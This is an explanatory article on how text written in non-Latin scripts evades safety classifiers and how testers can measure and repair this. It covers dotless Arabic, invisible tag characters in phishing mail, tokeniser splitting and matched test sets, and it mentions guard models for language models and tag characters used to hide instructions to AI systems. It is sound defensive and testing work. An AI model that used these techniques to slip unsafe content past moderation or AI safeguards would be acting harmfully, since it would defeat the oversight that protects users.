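# Evasion of text safety classifiers in non-Latin scripts: how it works, how to test for it and how to repair it

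## How non-Latin text is stored, displayed and classified

A text safety classifier is a model that labels a message as safe or unsafe, or assigns it a category of harm such as hate speech or threats. Social networks run these classifiers on posts and comments, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Evasion means getting an unsafe message past the classifier while keeping it readable to people. The writer may write the message in another script (a set of written signs, such as Arabic, Devanagari or Latin, which several languages may share), add marks to its letters, replace letters with look-alikes, or insert invisible characters.

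People evade safety classifiers in English too, but evasion is easier in languages such as Hindi, Bangla, Arabic, Thai and Korean. This is partly because developers train many classifiers mainly on Latin-script text in standard spelling, and partly because of how computers handle these languages' scripts. The word हिन्दी ("Hindi" written in Devanagari, the language's own script) illustrates this handling.

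### Code points, bytes and what a reader counts

Unicode, the character standard behind nearly all modern text, gives each character a number, its code point. Typing हिन्दी produces six of them.

| Character | Code point | Role in the word | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ह | U+0939 | consonant h | E0 A4 B9 |
| ◌ि | U+093F | vowel sign, short i | E0 A4 BF |
| न | U+0928 | consonant n | E0 A4 A8 |
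| ◌् | U+094D | virama, which removes the vowel after n | E0 A5 8D |
| द | U+0926 | consonant d | E0 A4 A6 |
| ◌ी | U+0940 | vowel sign, long i | E0 A5 80 |

Three of the six are combining marks, which are drawn on, under or around the letter before them. They are needed because a Devanagari consonant has a built-in vowel, usually a short a, so ह on its own reads "ha". A vowel sign replaces the built-in vowel and the virama removes it, as the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, explains in its chapter on South Asian scripts.

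To store or send the word, software converts its code points into bytes, most often using a scheme called UTF-8. *Character encodings*, a primer from the web standards body W3C, explains that UTF-8 uses one byte for each character of basic English text, two for characters in several other alphabets, three for the rest of the first 65,536 positions, and four beyond that. Each Devanagari code point takes three bytes, so हिन्दी takes 18 bytes, while the Latin spelling "Hindi" takes five.

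Readers perceive fewer units in हिन्दी than its six code points or eighteen bytes. Unicode approximates these perceived units with grapheme clusters, which are runs of code points that software should treat as one item when, for example, moving a cursor. Under the current rules of the Unicode Consortium (2026), the word has two clusters (हि and न्दी). Before version 15.1, released in 2023, a cluster always ended after a virama, so the same word had three. If a tester reports altering "one character in ten" without naming the unit, the phrase could describe three or four different experiments.

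### From code points to the screen

The displayed order of the letters differs from the stored order. The short i is stored second but appears first on the screen, to the left of the consonant it follows in speech. The virama is not visible because the font draws न as a half-letter joined to द. A joined form of two or more consonants is called a conjunct, and whether one appears depends on the font. Ishida (2026), in *Devanagari (Hindi) Orthography Notes*, shows this with रीट्वीट ("retweet"). One font joins the consonants in the middle of the word, while another keeps them separate and shows the virama below, even though the code points are identical.

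The reverse also happens, and it matters more for a classifier. Hindi has a second ordinary spelling of the same word, हिंदी, in which a dot above the line replaces the n and its virama, leaving five code points instead of six. People who use this spelling aren't trying to hide anything, and a reader may hardly notice which spelling a text uses.

Other pairs look exactly alike. The letter आ has its own code point, but the two code points for the letter अ and the vowel sign ◌ा can look the same when typed together. The Unicode Consortium lists 17 Devanagari vowel letters that people can imitate this way and puts the imitations in a column headed "Do Not Use". This is advice to writers and programmers, so anyone can still type the imitations.

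### How other scripts differ

Bangla works much like Devanagari, and Unicode lays out the two scripts on a common plan. W3C notes that a Bangla speaker may regard ক্ষ as a single letter, although it consists of two consonants with a virama between them.

Arabic poses nearly the opposite problem. Writers usually leave out the short vowels, which are combining marks above and below the letters, and the Unicode Consortium describes text without them as the normal case. The three letters كتب can mean "he wrote" or "books", and readers tell which from context. Adding the vowels for "he wrote" gives كَتَبَ, which has twice as many code points and is at least as readable. If a classifier is trained on ordinary Arabic posts, its training data will contain the form without vowels far more often.

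Thai consonants carry a built-in vowel too, and vowel signs and tone marks modify it. According to the Unicode Consortium, all tone marks and some vowel signs sit above or below the consonant and come after it in memory, while most vowel signs take up a full letter's width in the line. The common word ที่ ("at") stacks a vowel sign and a tone mark on one consonant, so it has three code points but is one grapheme cluster. Thai forms no conjuncts. According to W3C's *Thai Script Resources*, spaces in Thai separate phrases, not words. Software that needs Thai words therefore has to find them first, a difficulty that Hindi lacks. It typically uses a dictionary, and an unexpected mark in the middle of a word can disrupt the search.

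Korean writing, Hangul, groups its letters into square syllable blocks. The block 각 ("gak") contains three letters. Unicode has one code point for the whole block and also separate code points for the letters, which a suitable font assembles into the same block. The syllable therefore looks the same whether it takes up three bytes or nine in UTF-8. Of the scripts covered here, Hangul has the clearest units for a reader, but most Korean text can still be encoded in both ways.

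### What normalisation makes equal

Equivalent spellings cause trouble in searching and sorting, so programmers use normalisation, which rewrites text by fixed rules to give equivalent spellings the same code points. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two grades of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should look and behave the same, like the two encodings of 각. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers variants that may look different, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5.

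Two grades, each with the choice of leaving characters taken apart or putting them back together, give four forms.

| Form | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | takes characters apart, canonical equivalents only | 각 becomes its three letters |
| NFC | does the same, then recombines | A followed by a combining ring becomes Å |
| NFKD | takes apart compatibility variants as well | the single character ﬁ becomes f and i |
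| NFKC | does the same, then recombines | half-width ｶ with its half-width voicing mark becomes ガ |

The algorithm sorts certain combining marks into a standard order after it takes characters apart and before it recombines them. A letter with a dot above and a dot below therefore gets the same encoding whichever dot the writer typed first.

The Devanagari letter क़, a k with a dot below for a sound borrowed from Persian and Arabic, can be stored as one code point or as a pair. NFC would normally be expected to produce the single code point, but the standard excludes it from recombination, so all four normalisation forms produce the pair. Ishida doubts that people who type Hindi know or follow such rules, and expects Devanagari text always to contain a mixture. Normalisation removes that mixture, which is useful even where evasion is not a concern.

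All four forms, however, leave हिन्दी unchanged, because none of its six code points decomposes or combines with a neighbour. They also do not convert हिन्दी to हिंदी, since Unicode does not treat the two spellings as equivalent, and they do not replace the two-part imitation of आ with the single character. A developer who reports that a classifier "normalises Unicode" has therefore dealt with some of the alternative encodings but left many in place. The K forms convert more characters, but the Unicode Consortium warns against applying them blindly because they can erase meaningful distinctions.

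### From code points to tokens

Before a modern classifier processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are often parts of words and which the model handles as single units. The tokeniser then replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary, and the classifier works with these numbers rather than directly with code points.

The most common way to build that vocabulary is byte pair encoding (BPE), which Brahma, Karthika and colleagues (2025) describe in *MorphTok*, a study of tokenisation for Hindi and Marathi. The program splits a large collection of text into single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this thousands of times and saves the merges in order. To tokenise a new word, it splits the word in the same way and applies the saved merges in the same order.

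If the collection held plenty of Hindi, early merges might join ह with its vowel sign and द with its own, later ones might build न्दी, and a last one might join हि to न्दी, making the whole word हिन्दी a single token. If someone inserts an invisible character between हि and न्दी, the two are no longer adjacent, so the last merge can't happen and the word stays in pieces. Rare sequences also stay in pieces, because the collection held too few examples of them for the program to create a merge. A model can learn what a series of fragments means if it sees that series often enough in training, but most unusual spellings appear too rarely for that.

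A tokeniser that starts from characters can hold only some of Unicode's characters in its vocabulary, and it replaces any other with a placeholder for "unknown". The tokeniser of BERT, Google's widely used 2018 language model, replaces the whole word if it cannot match every part. An unsafe word and a harmless one can then reach the model as the same placeholder, so the model cannot distinguish them. A tokeniser that starts from bytes avoids this because the 256 byte values can represent any text.

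Byte-level tokenisation produces longer token sequences for non-Latin text. Without any merges, हिन्दी becomes 18 tokens, while "Hindi" becomes five. Byte-level tokens may also end in the middle of a character. Four of the six code points in हिन्दी begin with the bytes E0 A4, and a tokeniser can easily learn that pair as a token even though it doesn't represent a letter.

Brahma and colleagues ran 1,024 Hindi sentences from a translation benchmark through existing tokenisers and counted how often each one separated a vowel sign from its consonant and made it a token by itself. This could happen twice in the word हिन्दी, which has two vowel signs.

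| Tokeniser | Developed for Indian languages | Vowel signs left as separate tokens | Average per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 12,330 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | no | 2,157 | 2.1 |
| Nanda | yes | 454 | 0.4 |
| Sarvam-1 | yes | 325 | 0.3 |
| Constrained BPE, the study's own method | yes | 0 | 0 |

Constrained BPE has a count of zero because it attaches every vowel sign to the preceding character before merging begins. Among the other four tokenisers, all from 2024 models, Llama's separated about 38 times as many signs as Sarvam's on the same sentences. Neither the script nor standard BPE is enough to explain the high counts, although the study attributes them to standard BPE. When Brahma and colleagues trained an ordinary BPE tokeniser on Hindi with 32,000 merges, it averaged 1.10 tokens per word on the same benchmark, so most words stayed whole. The share of the vocabulary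 that a developer gives to Hindi seems to matter more.

Separate tokens for vowel signs are a reason to test a classifier on Hindi, but the counts do not predict how many messages it will miss. The study tested translation and language modelling, not safety classification, and keeping vowel signs attached changed translation quality only a little. At 32,000 merges, an automatic quality score rose from 0.616 to 0.627 for translation from Hindi to Marathi and stayed at about 0.596 from Marathi to Hindi.

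Splitting a word into fragments can introduce a misleading meaning as well as dilute the original one. Brahma and colleagues give the example of खुलता ("opens"), which BPE split into खु (meaningless) and लता (a climbing plant). The text was ordinary Hindi in standard spelling, with no attempt to disguise it.

### From tokens to a label

Safety classifiers come in several designs, and a change in the code points affects each differently.

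The simplest kind is a keyword filter, which searches each message for forbidden strings, usually without a tokeniser. Its failures are easy to predict. If the list contained हिन्दी, for example, the filter would always catch that spelling but would miss हिंदी unless someone had added the second spelling or written a rule to cover it.

A fine-tuned encoder learns from examples. Developers take a model such as BERT, already trained on a great deal of general text, and train it further on messages that people have labelled. The encoder condenses the tokens of a message into a list of numbers, *h*, and a small final layer turns that list into a score between 0 and 1:

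*p*(unsafe) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator, the classifier labels the message "unsafe". Changing the code points changes the tokens, which changes *h* and therefore the score. The change may be slight or may move the score across the threshold, and only a test can show which.

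A guard model is any safety classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of a language model. It can be an encoder, but many guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned to write out a label, often with a category of harm. These use the tokeniser of the model they are based on. Meta made Llama Guard 3 from Llama-3.1-8B, and Google made ShieldGemma from Gemma 2, both in 2024, so the first two rows of the table above also show how those guard models split Hindi text.

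An operator can also skip the training and give a general language model a prompt containing the rules, the message and a request for a label. Large models are trained on text in many languages and spellings, which gives them a better chance of recognising an odd form. However, the label may depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the message, and a call to a large model costs far more than a call to an encoder. Operators often combine designs, using a cheap filter first and a slower model for doubtful cases. A message that the filter labels safe may then never reach the model that would have interpreted it correctly.

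### The gap between encoding and appearance

All of these designs share a weakness, which is that the classifier receives code points while people read the displayed text, and text that looks the same can be encoded in many ways. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) calls this the visualisation gap. Let *r*(*x*) be the picture that a string of code points *x* produces on the screen, and *f*(*x*) the label that the classifier gives *x*. If two different strings *x* and *y* have *r*(*x*) = *r*(*y*), a reader cannot tell them apart, but nothing in the classifier's design guarantees that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*). Normalisation guarantees the same label only for pairs that it rewrites into the same string.

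The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in web addresses and user names, where a machine easily distinguishes any two character sequences but people may not. A system can refuse troublesome characters in names, but a classifier has to accept whatever people write. That includes joiners, which are invisible characters that control whether adjacent letters connect. Correct spelling in Persian and Sinhala sometimes requires them.

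The problem extends beyond text that looks identical, because people can also read text that looks plainly different. Examples are a word with an extra mark over one letter and romanised text, meaning a language like Hindi written in Latin letters. "Hindi" and हिन्दी share no code points, and no normalisation form maps one onto the other, yet anyone who reads both scripts recognises them as the same word.

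## Which alterations people make to get past filters

There are far more ways to alter a message and keep it readable than anyone could test, so it makes sense to start with the alterations people already use. One well-documented case in a non-Latin script is the altering of Arabic text in May 2021.

### Arabic without its dots

In May 2021, a dispute over the eviction of Palestinian families from the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of East Jerusalem grew into an eleven-day war between Israel and Hamas. Many Arabic speakers complained that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were removing posts supporting the Palestinians. Some began to spell differently, and the change that attracted most attention was leaving the dots off Arabic letters.

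Arabic dots distinguish one letter from another, so unlike the short vowels, they are not optional. Language Magazine gives the example of د (d) and ذ (dh), which share a basic shape. Unicode gives each its own code point, so a writer who drops the dot replaces one letter with another, and no normalisation form changes it back. Practised readers fill in missing dots from context, as they do missing vowels, but it takes effort. Without dots, for example, بيت ("house") and بنت ("girl") look the same.

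The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, reported at the time that users also moved the dots, mixed Arabic and Latin letters, dropped a letter, changed the order of letters or added an extra word after each word. Al-Monitor's *How Egyptians are using an ancient Arabic script to evade censors* (2021) describes activists, especially in Egypt, putting spaces or foreign symbols between the letters of a word. Five friends built a website, Tajawz, that disguised ordinary Arabic automatically, and it had nearly a million visits within days of opening on 17 May.

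Disguised Arabic is harder to read and write, and Mona Elswah, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, told The National that people could not keep it up for long. People were still using it three years later. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a Center for Democracy & Technology study of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, drew on 14 interviews, five focus groups and a survey of 111 users. Participants described dotless spelling and replacing letters with digits. They also described surrounding a sensitive post with unrelated ones, using a watermelon emoji for the Palestinian flag, and avoiding certain words. These last three tactics change what people post rather than how they spell it, so they need a different kind of test.

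One example in the study is the greeting جمعة مباركة ("blessed Friday"), which a user might write with five different changes as حـــــمـــــعـه مـــــٮـــــارکـــــه.

| Ordinary | Altered | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| ج U+062C | ح U+062D | Losing the dot produces another everyday letter |
| ب U+0628 | ٮ U+066E | Losing the dot produces a character that is very rare in modern Arabic text |
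| ة U+0629 | ه U+0647 | Losing both dots produces a spelling that many people use anyway |
| ك U+0643 | ک U+06A9 | The Persian k replaces the Arabic one and looks the same in this position |
| nothing | ـ U+0640 | Tatweel, a character that lengthens the line between letters, stretches the word |

The gaps that Elswah describes as additional spaces are actually tatweels, which people also use for emphasis or decoration. A tester who worked from the description or a screenshot would build the wrong test. A rule that looked for rare characters would catch ٮ but miss ح, which is a common letter. None of the four Unicode normalisation forms undoes any of the five changes.

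Press reports and focus groups show that a tactic exists, but not how common it is. For *Lexical algorithmic resistance*, a study of how users disguised pro-Palestinian posts from the events of May 2021 to the war that began in October 2023, Hosny and Nasef (2025) scraped Facebook and extracted the most frequent techniques and keywords. They also mapped where the users were and found regional differences, so a list of evasions collected in Egypt may not suit Morocco. *What Happens When Your Voice Is Algorithmically Silenced?* (2025), their summary for the journal's blog, mentions words broken into syllables and "unpainted" script, which appears to mean script without dots. Scraping can collect only posts that are online at the time, so it over-represents tactics that work, or at least do no harm.

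### Mistaken removals as a motive

Hosny and Nasef call these tactics resistance, and the people who used them had reason to think the platforms made mistakes. Instagram users said the platform had hidden or removed their footage of an Israeli raid on the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem. Hyperallergic's *People Are Using an Ancient Method of Writing Arabic* (2021) reported that Facebook, Instagram's owner, called the removals "enforcement errors". Facebook also confirmed to The National that it had restricted hashtags naming the mosque. According to internal documents, it did so because an extremist organisation shares the name.

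Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, examined a larger set of removals. In May 2021 they invited Arab users to submit posts that Facebook had deleted, and they kept the 448 that came with full details. They then hired 106 Arab reviewers without telling them that the posts came from Facebook or had been removed. Ten reviewers checked each post against a translation of Facebook's rules. To catch careless work, they mixed in 50 posts with obvious answers and excluded any reviewer who got fewer than 80% of those right.

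At least seven of the ten reviewers found no violation of Facebook's rules in 236 posts (53%), and at least seven found a violation in 147 (33%). They were divided over the other 65. Based on their own opinions instead of the rules, at least seven would have removed only 72 posts. An announcement from the University of Edinburgh, *Deleted posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* (2025), describes all the posts outside the 53% as violations, including the 65 on which the reviewers were divided.

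The 53% can't be read as Facebook's error rate, because participants volunteered their posts after seeing an appeal that began on one researcher's Facebook page, and 93% of the participants called Facebook "highly biased". The reviewers may also have misjudged posts about the Palestinian resistance, including Hamas, which made up about 41% of the total. Facebook's rules forbid praise of organisations engaged in terrorism, but reviewers tended to see a violation when a post attacked a group of people and not when it supported the resistance. Magdy and colleagues leave open whether Facebook applied its rules wrongly or the reviewers misunderstood them.

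The study gives testers a reason not to equate disguise with harm. Someone whose harmless post was removed may well disguise the next harmless one. A test set therefore needs both safe and unsafe messages in dotless script, labeled by meaning. If every dotless message in the set were unsafe, a classifier could get them all right just by detecting missing dots.

### Invisible characters in phishing mail

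Spammers use similar methods. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a campaign of phishing, or fraudulent email designed to extract money or passwords, that Microsoft observed. The senders put a single tag character inside words such as "funding". Tag characters are a block of mostly invisible code points that Unicode originally provided for marking the language of a text, and security researchers already knew them as a way to hide instructions to AI systems. The recipient saw a normal word, but the extra character could split it when a keyword filter or tokeniser processed it.

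On 8 February 2026 Microsoft's detection rule matched about 21,000 messages, and the next day it matched more than 1.3 million. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February and stayed high on weekdays until mid-May. It fell to almost zero every weekend, which is typical of scheduled bulk sending.

Such numbers show that senders kept trying, but not that they succeeded. Microsoft reports that its email product flagged over 99% of the messages using signals that did not depend on detecting the tag characters, such as sender and link reputation. That result applies to a whole mail system, whereas a safety classifier that receives only the text of a comment cannot check the sender's reputation.

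The first version of the detection rule flagged every message that contained a tag character, including harmless ones with the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, which Unicode encodes with tag characters. The rule had to be corrected to exclude those flags. With that exclusion, a tag character in ordinary email is a strong sign of something odd. Joiners are not as reliable a sign, because correct Persian contains them.

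Dotless Arabic is visible and tiring to read, so people have a reason to stop using it when they no longer feel they need it. Invisible characters don't make text harder to read, and software can insert them in millions of messages. A tester needs examples of both kinds of alteration.

### People who aren't evading anything

People also produce unusual strings when they are writing normally. A Bangla speaker may type "ami bhalo achi" or "ami valo achi" ("I am well"), and a Hindi speaker may type "main theek hoon" or "mai thik hu" ("I'm fine"). Romanised text like this has no single standard spelling, and most people who write it are not trying to evade a filter.

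Arabic speakers also have a romanised form, Arabizi, which uses digits for some sounds that Latin letters lack, such as 3 for ع and 7 for ح. Elswah says it arose because platforms did not support Arabic script and many Arabic speakers are bilingual. Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026) point out that most language-processing research treats Arabizi as a temporary result of those technical limits. They asked speakers how they use it and compared writing habits in Algerian, Egyptian, Lebanese, Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic. Testers covering several countries should collect examples from each, because one list of spellings may not represent them all.

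Elswah's participants named replacing letters with digits as a way to avoid detection, but digits are also part of normal spelling in Arabizi. Someone who writes "3arabi" ("Arabic") could be evading a filter or just spelling normally. A rule that treated digits inside words as suspicious would therefore label many safe texts unsafe.

Keyboards and fonts can also produce unusual encodings without the writer's knowledge. Zawgyi, for example, is a Burmese font with its own encoding. Facebook's *Update on Myanmar* (2018) put its share at over 90% of phones in Myanmar. Zawgyi uses the same range of code points as standard Unicode but arranges them differently. In the syllable မေ ("may"), the vowel appears to the left of the consonant. Unicode stores the consonant first, as it does with the short i in हिन्दी, while Zawgyi text normally has the vowel first. Text written in one system appears garbled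 on a phone set up for the other.

This affected moderation while Facebook was under heavy criticism for hate speech against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), a company official acknowledged that Facebook's automated systems had difficulty interpreting Burmese script because of how fonts rendered it, which made slurs hard to identify. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* (2019) explained that the same inconsistencies made it harder to train classifiers.

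Facebook converted everything to Unicode before classification. Zawgyi and Unicode share code points, so software cannot recognise Zawgyi from any single character. Facebook therefore used posts whose encoding it already knew to train a model that estimated which encoding was more likely to have produced a given sequence. The model was less accurate on very short messages. Facebook gave no figures for how many unsafe posts its classifiers missed before and after the change, so this case does not show how large the effect was.

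A classifier should give a message the label it would deserve in standard spelling, whether the writer was evading the classifier, following a habit or using an old phone. It is often impossible to distinguish these cases from the string alone.

### Why sightings do not give a success rate

To measure how often evasion succeeds, a researcher has to know how many altered messages people tried to post and compare them with the same messages unaltered. A platform could do this with its own records, and a tester can do it in a controlled experiment, but nobody can do it just by looking at what is online. For example, if a researcher finds 900 dotless posts on a social network, the platform may have removed another 100 or another 8,100, and the 900 might also have stayed up in ordinary spelling.

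A post's disappearance doesn't show that a filter caught it, either. For *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), Human Rights Myanmar followed 232 posts that it had judged to be hate speech serious enough to restrict under international law. More than half disappeared before the group reported them, and it could not determine whether automated moderation, reports from users or the people who posted them were responsible.

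Users' confidence in a tactic is weak evidence that it is effective, because they cannot see how posts are moderated. Farag and colleagues, who studied Arabic posts on Facebook through online observation and expert interviews, describe the "folk theories" that people form about moderation. A tactic can spread because people believe it works, even if it does not. The language-processing researchers and company employees whom Elswah interviewed had better information, and they thought such tactics might succeed for a time. One researcher added that users have to keep inventing new forms because platforms retrain their models on the old ones. We therefore cannot tell from a 2021 report whether an evasion still works against a classifier trained in 2026.

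A search for one tactic also misses evasion that uses other tactics, so its count is a poor guide to the total. Microsoft detected the phishing campaign by looking for tag characters, but the campaign began before its senders adopted them and continued after they largely stopped using them.

### A profile for each language

Sightings of altered text are still good enough for deciding what to test. A tester can gather them from public posts, press reports and native speakers, and record them in a one-page profile of the language. Each entry should contain the code points, copied from a real message, with the date and country. The tester should then ask native speakers whether they can read the form and whether they would write it themselves when they aren't trying to evade a filter. If they would, it is an informal spelling, even if evaders use it too.

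The table lists what to record and fills in the profile for Arabic.

| Entry | What to record | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts in use | Every script in which people write the language, and common mixtures | Arabic script; Latin letters with digits (Arabizi); Arabic mixed with French, especially in the Maghreb |
| Optional marks | Marks that writers can add or leave out without misspelling the word | Short vowels, the sign for a doubled consonant and the sign for no vowel, all usually left out; the dots are not optional |
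| Required joiners | Invisible characters that correct spelling needs | None in ordinary words, but Persian, which shares the script, needs the zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ) |
| Common informal spellings | Forms that people use with nothing to hide | ه for final ة; plain ا for أ, إ or آ; ى for final ي, especially in Egypt; repeated letters; words stretched with tatweel |
| Keyboard and font effects | Different encodings of what looks like the same text | Persian ک and ی for ك and ي; single characters for joined letters, such as ﻻ, from older software |
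| Known evasions | Forms that people have used to avoid moderation, with the year of the report | Missing or moved dots, Latin letters among Arabic ones, dropped or reordered letters, spaces or symbols inside words (2021); digits for letters, stretched dotless words (2024); words split into syllables (2025) |

Testers should start with the informal spellings and keyboard effects, because a classifier that misreads them will make mistakes every day, even when no one is trying to evade it. They should then test the evasions that several sources report, such as missing dots, and finally those that only one source reports. Some changes belong in more than one row. Tatweel and ه for ة are everyday habits that also appear in the disguised "blessed Friday", so testers should try them alone and combined with missing dots.

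A profile does not transfer from one language to another. In Bangla, for instance, the entry for required joiners would include the zero-width joiner (ZWJ), because the usual spelling of র‍্যাম ("RAM", as in computer memory) contains one. Without it, the first two consonants take a different shape.

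## Building matched test texts and scoring the classifier

A language profile lists the alterations worth testing. To measure their effect, a tester needs a matched set, in which each message appears in several forms with the same label. If a classifier catches a message in ordinary spelling but misses the same message with an invisible character in one word, the character is the likely cause, because nothing else has changed. Comparing ordinary posts with dotless posts from a social network can't isolate the effect of removing the dots, because the two groups may also differ in topic, length and severity.

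### Collecting the messages

The set starts with safe and unsafe messages that native speakers wrote in ordinary spelling. At least two native speakers label each message by the classifier's written rules, and the tester drops any they cannot agree on. For *HateCheckHIn* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2022), a set of Hindi hate speech tests, the researchers also removed 43 cases that seemed unrealistic.

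Safe and unsafe messages should be similar in topic, length and tone. If every unsafe message is a short insult and every safe one is a long product review, a classifier can score well by measuring length. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on a guard model trained in 46 languages, describes a way to avoid this. For each harmful request in the training data, the developers wrote a harmless one on the same subject with much the same vocabulary, such as a legal or historical question. Such pairs are just as useful in a test set.

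Developers usually split their data into three parts, for training, choosing settings and final testing. All forms of a message have to go into the same part, as they do in *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026), a set of Bangla prompts in three written forms. Otherwise the classifier may train on a message in Bangla script and then recognise it in Latin letters in the final test, and its score will be too high. A search for duplicate strings won't find the problem, because the two forms have no letters in common. The HaloGuard developers therefore split their data by concept, keeping each message with its harmless counterpart, its altered versions and all its translations.

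Someone testing another company's classifier usually cannot see what it was trained on, so newly collected messages are safer than a public test set, which the company may have used in training.

### Altering one feature at a time

The table shows part of a matched set for the harmless message "There is a Hindi class tomorrow".

| Form | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | कल हिन्दी की कक्षा है | Nothing |
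| Second ordinary spelling | कल हिंदी की कक्षा है | A dot above the line replaces न् |
| Romanised | kal hindi ki kaksha hai | Every letter |
| Code-mixed | कल हिन्दी की class है | One word is now English |
| Added mark | क़ल हिन्दी की कक्षा है | The first letter has a dot below |
| Invisible character | Looks the same as the ordinary form | A zero-width space follows हि |

Each altered form differs from the ordinary one in a single feature. The disguised "blessed Friday" greeting combined five changes, so if a classifier failed on it, the tester could not tell which change was responsible. Combinations are worth testing after the single changes, since two alterations may have a large effect together even if each has little effect alone. The tester should also run the ordinary text through the alteration program with every alteration switched off, to check whether the program normalises text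 as a side effect.

The tester should state the strength of each alteration. The natural measure is marks per letter for added marks, and the share of words changed for romanised or code-mixed words. The tester should record both the intended strength and the strength reached, because some alterations leave certain words unchanged. An Arabic word without dotted letters, for example, stays the same in dotless script.

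Which words are altered matters as much as how many. A program that alters one word in ten at random will usually miss the offensive word, whereas a person trying to evade a filter would start with it. For *NoisyHate* (2023), a set of altered English comments, Ye, Le and Lee removed each word in turn, measured how much a classifier's score changed, and altered only one of the words whose removal changed the score most. Random choice better represents someone whose habits or keyboard produce unusual spellings throughout a message.

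Testing at a single strength of alteration gives an incomplete and often misleading result. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of unsafe messages in ordinary spelling, 22% with one added mark per ten letters, 45% with one mark per two letters and 90% with three marks per letter. If readers can make out only a fifth of the messages at the highest strength, few people would write that way, so the 45% matters more than the 90%, which alone would suggest that the classifier is almost useless. The tester should report a curve of miss rates from no alteration to the strongest, and a second curve showing the share of messages that readers still understand. Each stronger version should keep the changes of the weaker one and add more, so that the curve doesn't jump merely because the program picked different words.

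### Generated alterations and alterations people wrote

A program can make thousands of altered texts at any chosen strength, but they may not be texts that anyone would write. For *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead extracted more than 600,000 altered English spellings from real online text. Human judges rated attacks built from these spellings 50% better at preserving meaning and 40% better at passing for human writing than attacks from TextBugger, a program that invents its own spellings.

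Generated attacks can also go out of date. Ye and colleagues reran four altered sentences from earlier papers on Perspective, Google's comment-scoring service. The papers had reported that the alterations cut the toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, to between 0.07 and 0.27, but in 2022 the same sentences scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Altered spellings that people had written still led to more misses. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective missed 18.6% of the toxic comments in the new set in ordinary spelling and 32.8% after one word in each was altered. Both studies tested English text and predate today's models, so their numbers are only a historical record.

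A good test uses generated text to provide the curve and text that people wrote to check whether the curve covers alterations that occur in practice. A tester can collect real altered posts and ask a native speaker to restore the ordinary spelling, which produces matched pairs without a program. Like any posts found online, the collected posts over-represent tactics that get past moderation.

### Checking the display

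Before anyone judges the texts, the tester should open them on commonly used devices, including at least an Android phone, an iPhone and a desktop browser. Fonts may show an unsupported character as an empty box, put a dotted circle under a mark that has no letter to attach to, or break a conjunct apart. If a supposedly invisible character appears as a box on many phones, the tester should report that with the results.

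Text can also change before it reaches the reader or the classifier, because spreadsheets, messaging apps and web forms may remove invisible characters or normalise the text. A few lines of code can detect this by comparing the code points at the start and end of the process. Without this check, a classifier may appear to resist an alteration that never reached it.

### The Tibetan procedure

Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, describe one of the few complete procedures for a non-Latin script. Their four-stage system, HITL-GAT, combines programs that generate altered Tibetan text with people who decide which texts to keep.

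1. The researchers fine-tune an older and a newer language model on the same tasks. In the Tibetan study, these were sorting news titles into 12 topics and judging whether sentences were positive or negative.
2. Three programs replace syllables in the test texts, looking for versions that the older model gets wrong.
3. A filter removes texts with too many changes, and native readers judge the rest.
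4. The newer model labels the texts that remain, and its accuracy is the final score.

The filter in the third stage used edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The distance could be at most a tenth of the text's length, so a 40-character title could have up to four edits. Three readers then compared each altered text with the original and scored it from 1 to 5 for similarity in look and meaning. A 4 meant the reader found only slight changes after five seconds of careful attention, and a 5 meant the reader found none. A text stayed in the set only if all three readers gave it a 4 or a 5.

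This strictness is necessary. Cao and colleagues cite AdvGLUE, an English test set for which about 90% of automatically generated attack texts either changed the meaning or left readers in disagreement. They report reaching the same conclusion in Tibetan.

A safety test would need to change the procedure in several ways. The guidelines allow a 5 for text that looks the same *or* means the same, so a text can pass on looks alone. Changing only the dots can produce a different word, as with the Arabic pair بيت and بنت, so an insult could become harmless. HITL-GAT readers also did not relabel the altered texts, which matters more for threats than for news topics. The edit-distance filter suits small changes but would remove all romanised text, because every letter differs.

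In HITL-GAT, the three sizes of the newer model were right on 56%, 56% and 57% of the altered texts. These scores don't include the same texts in ordinary spelling, so they mix the effect of the alterations with mistakes the models would have made anyway. The set is also harder than a random sample of altered text, because the programs looked for texts that fooled an older model. That is useful for comparing new models, but a tester who wants to know how often an alteration works has to keep every altered text that readers accept, including those that didn't fool any model.

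### What to ask readers

In both HITL-GAT and NoisyHate, readers saw the altered text beside the original. That makes the altered text easier to read, because readers already know what it says. In a stricter check, readers see only the altered text, retype it in ordinary spelling and label it as safe or unsafe. They then see the original and judge whether the meaning is the same. No reader should be tested on two forms of the same message or know the classifier's result.

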